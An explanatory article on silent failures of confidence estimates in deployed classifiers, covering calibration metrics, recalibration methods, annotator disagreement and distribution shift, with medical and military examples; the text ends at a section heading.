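# When a deployed system's confidence estimate is wrong and nothing signals it

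## What a confidence estimate claims and how it can fail without warning

Many automated systems attach a confidence estimate to each answer, which is a number or a statement in words indicating how likely the answer is to be right. An image classifier might label a photograph "truck" with a score of 0.97. A hospital program might estimate a 4 percent chance that a tumour is malignant, which amounts to 96 percent confidence that it is benign. People use these estimates to decide which answers to act on and which to check first. When a system's performance falls but its estimates stay high, and no error message or alarm signals the change, the result is a silent failure. The people relying on the system may learn of it only from the damage it causes.

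An often-repeated example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program, which became public in December 2021. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, said the program had worked well under ideal conditions. At first its data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Then it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

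The only public record of this test is one general's remarks. Defense One does not give the program's name, the number of images or the method the program used to compute its confidence. The two reported figures are also ambiguous. The 25 percent could mean that a quarter of the detections were real missiles, or that the program found a quarter of the missiles present. The 90 percent could be an average score, or the share of detections that scored above some cut-off. Simpson also did not say how confident the program was on the data it handled well, so we can't tell whether its confidence fell at all on the data it handled badly.

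Later retellings have introduced errors without adding facts. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) ran the opening lines in its news digest of 13 December. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* called the missiles surface-to-air and the confidence a "confidence interval", which is a different statistical concept. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. The story is a fair illustration of silent failure, but it can't support any claim about how large or common such failures are.

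*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which image classifiers were trained to recognise broad categories from only some of the subtypes in each, then tested on the other subtypes. The paper illustrates this with a network that learns "vehicle" from airplanes and cars and is then shown a ship. On one dataset of 17 categories of living things, a standard network, ResNet-50, dropped from 89 to 57 percent accuracy, while its average confidence dropped from 93 to 84 percent. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on four of the five datasets and by 7 to 13 points on the fifth, which consists of photographs of wild species. Confidence fell by 2 to 16 points across all five.

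Confidence did change slightly, but a user who sees 84 percent confidence has no reason to suspect 57 percent accuracy. The widest gap between confidence and accuracy in these experiments was about 46 points, compared with 65 in the usual reading of Simpson's remarks. Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch. When they instead started from a network already trained on a large image collection, the overconfidence shrank but did not disappear.

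### Three kinds of self-report

Defense One's headline calls the 90 percent a "success rate", which is different from a confidence estimate. Three kinds of report are easy to confuse here, and each has to be checked against different evidence.

A confidence estimate applies to one output, but it can't be checked from that output alone. If a detection scored 0.9 turns out to be wrong, that doesn't show that the score was wrong, because one in ten such detections should be wrong. Checking requires many outputs with similar scores and a label for each, meaning the recorded true outcome, such as that a tumour was malignant or an object was a truck.

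An outcome record is a system's log of whether its own action worked. Patriot missile batteries kept such records in the 1991 Gulf War, but *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the data needed to determine how well the missile had performed did not exist. An AI agent's message that it has finished a task is also an outcome record. A single entry in an outcome record can be true or false, and it can be checked against evidence of what happened that did not pass through the system.

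A headline figure, such as "94 percent accurate", is a developer's number for the system in general. It comes from a test on a particular set of cases, and buyers can check it by rerunning the test on their own cases. Results can vary widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* recounts that when outside researchers evaluated the first sepsis model from Epic, a medical-records company, its ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones ranged from worse than chance to strong.

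Accuracy can also vary within one place, and an average doesn't show this. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that the Pentagon's targeting software, Maven, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. A commander who knows only the overall figure will trust the software too much in fog. That figure stays the same whatever the weather, whereas a confidence estimate could fall in fog because the system computes a new one for every input.

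### Accuracy, base rates and alarms

The ADNEX model illustrates the basic measures. It estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines its results on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The base rate, meaning the share of cases with the condition, was therefore 49 percent. Doctors often treat a probability of 10 percent or more as high risk. At that threshold the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. It cleared the other 316, of whom 20 had cancer.

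Accuracy, the share of all cases the model classified correctly, was 79 percent (414 rightly flagged plus 296 rightly cleared, out of 894). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, was 72 percent (414 out of 578). PPV is more relevant to a doctor whose patient has been flagged.

Suppose a clinic uses the same model on 1,000 women, only 50 of whom have cancer, and the model still catches 95 percent of the cancers and wrongly flags 36 percent of the benign tumours. It will flag 48 women with cancer and 339 without, so PPV falls from 72 percent to 12 percent. Each alarm looks exactly as it did in the first hospital, but seven out of eight are now false. Accuracy is a poor guide in this clinic as well. The model gets 66 percent of cases right, while a program that cleared every patient would get 95 percent right.

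A changed base rate is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* formally defines such a shift in medical data as a change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, so that some combinations of patient and outcome become more common and others rarer. New clinical protocols, the seasons and recording errors can all cause it. The Air Force program had another kind of shift, in which the missiles looked different from above but, as far as anyone has said, had not become rarer or more common.

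### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to positive cases than to negative ones (or, for a confidence estimate, to right answers than to wrong ones). The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has cancer with one who doesn't. The patient with cancer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

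Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the cases it gives 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should turn out right. If the Air Force program gave 100 detections a score of 0.9, about 90 should have been missiles, but by Simpson's figures about 25 were.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Dividing all five scores in the example by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.83, though the sickest patient's stated risk falls to 0.9 percent. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would also leave its AUROC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. ADNEX's actual probabilities ranked the 894 women well (AUROC 0.91) but understated their risk, with 23 percent more cancers than the probabilities added up to.

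This matters whenever somebody acts on the number itself. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. On data from 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Under the traditional rule of intervening at a risk of 20 percent, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 would select 110. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

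The reverse fault is also possible. Suppose 5 percent of a clinic's patients have cancer, and a program gives every patient a risk of 5 percent. The program is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless, because it doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have cancer. Weather forecasters call this kind of forecast "climatology". According to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, it has no sharpness, meaning that it never predicts anything out of the ordinary.

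Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that because a useless system can still be calibrated, calibration measures should not be used to evaluate finished systems at all. They would score probabilities by the cost of the decisions based on them, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. By this measure, a somewhat miscalibrated system with good discrimination can beat a calibrated one with none, and they point out that miscalibration is easy to repair by adding a step that transforms the scores. This is a sound way to choose between systems on a test set. It is less reassuring for a system already in use, because fitting the added step requires labels from the system's current conditions, and somebody has to suspect a problem before collecting them.

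### Why no alarm goes off

Given an unfamiliar picture, an image classifier computes a score for each of its categories, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and outputs the category with the largest number. That number, the maximum softmax probability, is the standard confidence estimate for classifiers of this kind. No step in the calculation checks whether the answer is correct. After a distribution shift, the classifier still outputs a label and a number between 0 and 1, with no crash or delay to signal an error.

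Safeguards often depend on the same confidence score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes how deployed vision models accept a prediction automatically when its score reaches a threshold and abstain when it does not. Abstaining, or passing the case to a person, is called deferral. If the threshold is 0.8 and 100 detections all score around 0.9, but only 25 are right, the system accepts all 100, including the 75 errors. A supervisor watching the deferral rate will see zero, which suggests that the system is working well.

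Raising the threshold helps only if wrong answers score lower than right ones, and that ordering also gets worse under shift. Su and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on four of their datasets when the subtypes were new, and by 0.05 on the wild-species photographs. More errors therefore get through at any given rate of deferral. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because it doesn't change their order.

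*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), an independent researcher's survey, classed 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53 percent) as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The percentage is not a rate for AI systems at large. The incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, so failures that nobody ever noticed are missing. Bajaj also uses the term "AI system" broadly, counting the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software as one.

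Bajaj's definition of a silent failure is more useful than the count based on it. A failure is silent relative to a set of measurements if every measurement in the set looks as it would if the system were working. The blindness is structural if no measurement of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if one could but nobody has installed it. The Air Force learned of its program's errors because this was a test and someone knew where the missiles were. A unit in the field would not have known that, but it would presumably have known the angle of its sensor. If so, a simple comparison with the angles in the training data would have given a warning before the first wrong detection, and the blindness would have been incidental.

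## Measuring whether confidence matches results

To measure calibration, an evaluator first collects cases that have both a stated confidence and a label. These should come from the setting where people will use the system, and the system must not have trained on them. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, then calculates the average confidence and the accuracy, or share of right answers, in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration plot. Finally, the evaluator condenses the diagram into one of several summary numbers.

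Suppose an image classifier has labeled 1,000 photographs and someone has checked every label. The classifier outputs only three levels of confidence, so each level can serve as a bin.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and a perfectly calibrated system's points fall on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the classifier is overconfident. The gap is widest at 0.95, where people are least likely to check the answer. A plain diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents. Printing the counts is useful because a gap of 0.15 is strong evidence of miscalibration in a bin of 500 cases but very weak evidence in a bin of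 five.

Van Calster and colleagues repeat a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it. The example meets this minimum, with 720 right answers and 280 wrong ones. But a system that is right 98 percent of the time would need 10,000 labelled cases to produce 200 errors, so checking a more accurate system takes more labelling.

### Expected calibration error

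The usual summary in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k and N is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. Maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the example.

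The classifier's mean confidence is 0.835 and its accuracy is 0.72, a difference of 0.115. This equals its ECE only because every bin errs in the same direction. ECE ignores direction, so an underconfident system could have the same ECE. For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also computed a signed measure, mean confidence minus accuracy. They tested 11 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

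One of the six sets, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.031 against 0.063), but it was overconfident by about 3 points on average, while Claude was underconfident by about 4. These overall figures don't show how much the difficulty of the questions mattered. When guesses had to be within one year, the 11 models stated 34 percent confidence on average, but the true chance was under 10 percent.

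ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 72 of 100 cases at confidence 0.82 are right, and 98 of 100 at 0.88. In separate bins, they give an ECE of 0.10. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it. With limited data, narrow bins raise it. If a perfectly calibrated system has ten cases at 0.80 in a bin, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy.

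There are rules for choosing how many bins to use. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times the data allows twice the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Choosing bins is harder for language models because they mostly state a few round numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that ECE differed by up to about 13 percent of its value between 10 and 20 bins. A small difference between two published ECE figures therefore means little unless both were calculated with the same bins.

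Errors can cancel between different kinds of case that have the same stated confidence, and finer bins don't help with this. If the Pentagon's Maven software, which was right about 60 percent of the time overall, stated 0.60 for every object, its ECE would be zero, but it would be overconfident by more than 30 points in conditions such as bad weather. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration "strong" when the probabilities are right for every combination of inputs, which they consider practically unachievable. A partial remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each subgroup that might matter, as they did for ADNEX by menopausal status, but this works only if somebody thinks of the right subgroup.

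ECE ignores ranking too, so the classifier in the example would have an ECE of zero if it stated 0.72 for every photograph.

### The Brier score

The Brier score covers both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The classifier in the example scores 0.207.

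The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this number into parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a bin with stated confidence p and accuracy q, the average squared error is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the calibration error of the bin. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the confidence were exactly right. Averaging over the bins, with a for overall accuracy, gives:

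Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

These three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures error, so it should be low, which makes its name confusing. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the bins differs from the overall accuracy, and it should be high. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right.

In the example, reliability is 0.0148, resolution is 0.0091 and uncertainty is 0.2016. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, so this classifier fails the test. A program that stated 0.72 every time would score 0.2016, which is better than the classifier's 0.207. The classifier's confidence carries some information, because right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones (the AUROC is 0.62),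 but anyone who treats the confidence values as probabilities loses more from the overconfidence than they gain from the ranking.

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the base rate. A program that assigns every patient the average cancer risk scores 0.25 if 49 percent of patients have cancer and 0.0475 if 5 percent do, although it is no more useful in the second case. Resolution can also mislead on its own, because it measures how well predictions separate the outcomes even when the predictions are reversed. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, a classifier that gets every case exactly backwards has the highest possible resolution. The error appears only in the reliability term, which is then 1.

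### Calibration slope and intercept

Medical researchers often use two numbers that need no bins. Each stated probability p first becomes log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. A logistic regression then predicts the outcomes from these values:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds stated

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. The calibration intercept comes from a second regression that holds b at 1 and estimates only a. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high on average. The example has a slope of 0.44 and an intercept of about −0.8, so its probabilities are too extreme and, on average, too high.

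The intercept and slope can be used together to work out what kind of repair a model needs. ADNEX, which understated risk, had an intercept of 0.81 but a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its probabilities was about right. UB-ROSC, a score that estimates the chance of restoring a patient's heartbeat after cardiac arrest, had a similar fault in a Taiwanese city, where *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* found an intercept of 0.71 and a slope of 0.90. A model for coronary artery disease did worse when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so moving every estimate down by the same amount would not have been enough to correct it.

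Because the regression fits a straight line, a model can have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 while its calibration curve bends away from the diagonal. As with ECE, opposite errors in different subgroups can also cancel out. The slope and intercept need less data than the curve, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to compute only these two when the dataset is small.

### Recalibration by Platt and temperature scaling

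Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, is a common method of correcting miscalibrated scores in two-category problems. It replaces the classifier's probability with σ(az + b), where z is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The evaluator runs the trained classifier on labelled cases that were not in its training data, chooses the a and b that make those labels most probable, and uses the same a and b for every later case. If z is the stated log-odds, fitting a and b is the same regression that estimates the calibration slope.

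Temperature scaling is a simpler version that also works with many categories. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The evaluator saves the network's logits, its raw category scores before the softmax step, for a set of labelled cases. The evaluator then finds the single number T, called the temperature, that makes the true labels most probable when all the logits are divided by it, and divides every new case's logits by the same T. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The category with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

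If the classifier in the example has only two categories, the best T is about 2, and dividing the logits by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 0.67. Likewise, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. ECE falls from 0.115 to 0.017, and the Brier score falls from 0.207 to 0.193, so the classifier now scores better than the constant forecast of 0.72. The AUROC stays at 0.62. The error would probably be slightly larger on new cases, because T was chosen to fit these ones.

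Platt scaling does little better here, with an ECE of 0.015. Its second parameter matters more for a model like UB-ROSC, whose probabilities are consistently too low. With two categories, temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, so it can't raise them all. But adding parameters can also make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, which has thousands of parameters when there are 100 categories. On one network it raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.013.

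Both methods record how stated confidence related to accuracy in one set of cases. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the data for training, fitting and testing all come from the same distribution. In the example, T = 2 is right because answers given at 0.95 confidence were right 80 percent of the time. If the camera changes and those answers are now right 40 percent of the time, the system will still turn 0.95 into 0.81, because the division doesn't use new outcomes. A developer who writes that a system "has been calibrated" therefore tells a buyer very little without also saying when and on which cases.

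### Newer models after 2017

Guo and colleagues are usually cited for the claim that modern neural networks are overconfident. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the predicted probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, though they do not claim to have shown the cause.

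That mechanism still appears in newer models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed two image networks during training and the language model Llama3-8B during fine-tuning. In all three, expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved.

But we can no longer assume that image models are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer networks on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 categories, and found all of them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 percent versus 81.8 percent) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016.

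Hekler and colleagues also found that temperature scaling can worsen calibration on badly corrupted images. For EVA, another of the newer networks, ECE at the highest level of corruption was 0.034 worse with temperature scaling than without it, probably because the scaling had raised EVA's confidence to suit clean images and its accuracy fell on corrupted ones. The good results on ImageNet also did not carry over fully to medical images. After the researchers adapted the networks to these images, less accurate networks again tended to be worse calibrated.

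*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a language model's probabilities for the next word are generally well calibrated after its initial training on text, but become less so after the later training that turns it into an assistant. How well stated confidence is calibrated varies a lot between models. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good.

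Calibration was harder on mathematical proofs, where *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model. Almost all the models had their largest gaps between confidence and accuracy at high or very high confidence. Claude 4.5 Opus was off by only 0.05 at its highest confidence level, but by 0.22 in its worst bin. Because the results are so mixed, a model's age or general ability is a poor substitute for measuring its calibration on the task it will perform.

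### When people disagree about the right answer

Every measure so far treats the label as the truth, but the label is often a majority vote among people who disagreed. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that recalibrating to such votes can make confidence a worse guide to what a randomly chosen person would say.

Their simplest experiment uses artificial data in three clusters. Two are clear-cut. In the third, 70 percent of annotators would choose one category and 30 percent another, so the majority vote is the same for every case. Temperature scaling on the majority-vote labels pushes confidence in this cluster towards 1, although the best value is 0.70. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against the votes, but raised it from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against labels drawn from the annotators'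 actual split. An evaluator who had only the votes would have wrongly concluded that calibration had improved.

On real data the harm was milder. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small images. Scaling a ResNet-50 to the voted labels still reduced ECE against the human split slightly, from 0.050 to 0.043, but scaling to the split itself reduced it to 0.015. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, and people disagree far more about these than about the images. For the language model RoBERTa-Large, ECE was 0.106 after scaling to the voted labels and 0.032 after scaling to the full split. Tao and colleagues also report gains on skin-lesion images, but they simulated the dermatologists' disagreement, so this is weaker evidence about real clinics.

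Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with other models. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the split of human labels than one fitted to the split itself. The average difference was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The models had at most 340 million parameters, so the size of the effect in today's large models is unknown.

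Tao and colleagues got almost the same improvement from one randomly chosen annotation per case as from the full set. In the 70/30 cluster, about 30 percent of the single annotations will name the minority category, which is enough to fit the right confidence. Organisations that collect several opinions per case should therefore keep the individual records, not only the vote. Evaluating the resulting confidence is harder than fitting it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying comments with five labels each, notes that even a model that perfectly predicted how all annotators would split could not match five sampled labels exactly.

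All this assumes that the disagreement is legitimate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) considers annotators who simply make mistakes, and finds that recalibrating towards their level of agreement can worsen calibration to the true label. The split between annotators is a reasonable target for a question such as whether a comment counts as bullying, which may have no answer beyond what people think. But whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on what radiologists think of the scan, so the evaluator needs a biopsy result more than further opinions.

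## Why confidence stays high when conditions change

A classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries it learned in training. The calculation doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data. For example, a program that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour might measure redness on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute the log-odds of "ripe" as 10 × (redness − 0.5), which puts the boundary at 0.5. A tomato with a redness of 0.7 gets log-odds of 2, or 0.88 confidence. A red toy car with a redness of 0.95 lies further from the boundary, so it gets log-odds of 4.5, or 0.99 confidence.

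A neural network computes many features instead of one, but its last step works in much the same way, and training favours only the features that help separate its own categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so the network's internal features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard measure of distance from the training data had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

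*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves an extreme version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, then beyond some point αx stays in a single region, where the logit of category k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The gap between the largest logit and the next one therefore grows with α, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. With two categories, gaps of 2, 4 and 8 give confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by the temperature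 T.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't lie arbitrarily far from the training data. They also show that the problem comes from the network's design. Radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance to training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all categories when an input is far from every training example. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra category to a ReLU network can have a similar effect, because far from the training data its probability dominates those of the original categories.

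### Three kinds of shift

What happens to confidence depends on what has changed.

| Shift | Example | What stays the same | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | A new scanner or camera angle | The right answer for any given input | Unpredictable, but it often falls less than accuracy |
| Changed base rate (prevalence or label shift) | Cancer is rarer in a new clinic | What malignant and benign tumours look like | Each scan gets the same score as before, which is now wrong |
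| Changed relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | A new drug saves patients who used to die | The patients who arrive | None |

In the Air Force test, the inputs changed. A classifier's confidence on inputs unlike any in its training data depends on how its decision boundaries happen to extend to them, so its confidence could rise, fall or stay the same.

When the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome changes, the model still gives the same inputs the same scores. Suppose a model uses admission records to estimate that a group of pneumonia patients has a 20 percent risk of death, and the hospital then adopts a drug that halves deaths. New patients arrive with the same ages and blood pressures as before, so the model still estimates their risk at 20 percent, although only 10 percent now die. It would also estimate 20 percent if the hospital had instead adopted a cheaper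 drug that doubled deaths.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A changed base rate is the easiest shift to correct. In odds form, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a tumour on scan x is malignant:

P(malignant | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | malignant) / P(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the base rate. The first factor on the right depends only on what the two kinds of tumour look like, so it has the same value in the old clinic and the new one. Dividing the new clinic's equation by the old clinic's removes it:

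new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a model built at a base rate of 50 percent gives a scan a score of 0.90, and the new clinic's base rate is 5 percent. The score's original odds are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The base-rate odds fell from 1 to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the scan's odds must also be divided by 19. That gives about 0.47, a probability of 0.32. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.84, and only scores above about 0.994 still mean a risk of 90 percent or more. The same adjustment explains why the ADNEX model's PPV fell from 72 to 12 percent in the hypothetical clinic with 50 cancers per 1,000 women.

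The shift has made the model overconfident when it predicts that a tumour is malignant and underconfident when it predicts that one is benign. For example, a score of 0.10 means 90 percent confidence that the tumour is benign, but after the shift it should be 0.006, or 99.4 percent confidence.

These two errors can cancel out. Suppose the model gives only the scores 0.90 and 0.10, and 50 of 1,000 patients in the new clinic have cancer. The model flags 45 patients with cancer and 95 without, and clears 5 with cancer and 855 without. Only 32 percent of the alarms are right, but 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, which matches the model's 90 percent confidence in each answer. An evaluator who puts all the answers into one bin at 0.90 will calculate an ECE of zero. Checking alarms and all-clears separately would reveal both errors.

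The correction requires the new base rate, which an evaluator can sometimes estimate without labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) includes one such method, expectation-maximisation (EM), in its comparison of corrections. EM starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score for that guess, and takes the average corrected score as the next guess. In the example, where the model flags 140 of 1,000 patients, a first guess of 50 percent leads to estimates of 21, 12, 9 and 8 percent, and later estimates settle at the true value of 5 percent.

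This correction works only if the original scores were well calibrated. If 80 percent of the scans with a score of 0.90 were malignant in the old clinic, the right figure for the new one is 0.17, not 0.32. With more than two categories, the probabilities must be calibrated for every category, not only the one the classifier chooses, because the correction changes all of them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls this "complete calibration".

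The two kinds of tumour must also look the same in both clinics. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) sets out a procedure for medical images that includes a base-rate correction. Users must first verify that the outcome causes what appears in the image, as a disease causes visible signs. The procedure then assumes that the signs look the same as before and that the images are taken the same way. It still calls for validation on data from the new setting.

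If this assumption is false, the correction can make the risk estimates worse. Suppose that in the same example the base rate has stayed at 50 percent, but a new scanner hides most tumours. The model flags 90 of the 500 patients with cancer and 50 of the 500 without it. That makes 140 alarms, as before, so EM again estimates a base rate of 5 percent. The correction then lowers the stated risk for the 860 cleared patients from 10 percent to 0.6 percent, although 410 of them, or 48 percent, have cancer. The scores from the two clinics are identical, so the two cases can't be distinguished from unlabelled scores alone.

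In practice, different kinds of shift often occur together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks and tested them on realistic shifts in eight tasks with images such as photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. In four of the tasks, the base rates changed along with something else, such as the scanner, the location or the type of image.

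### From corrupted images to unfamiliar subtypes

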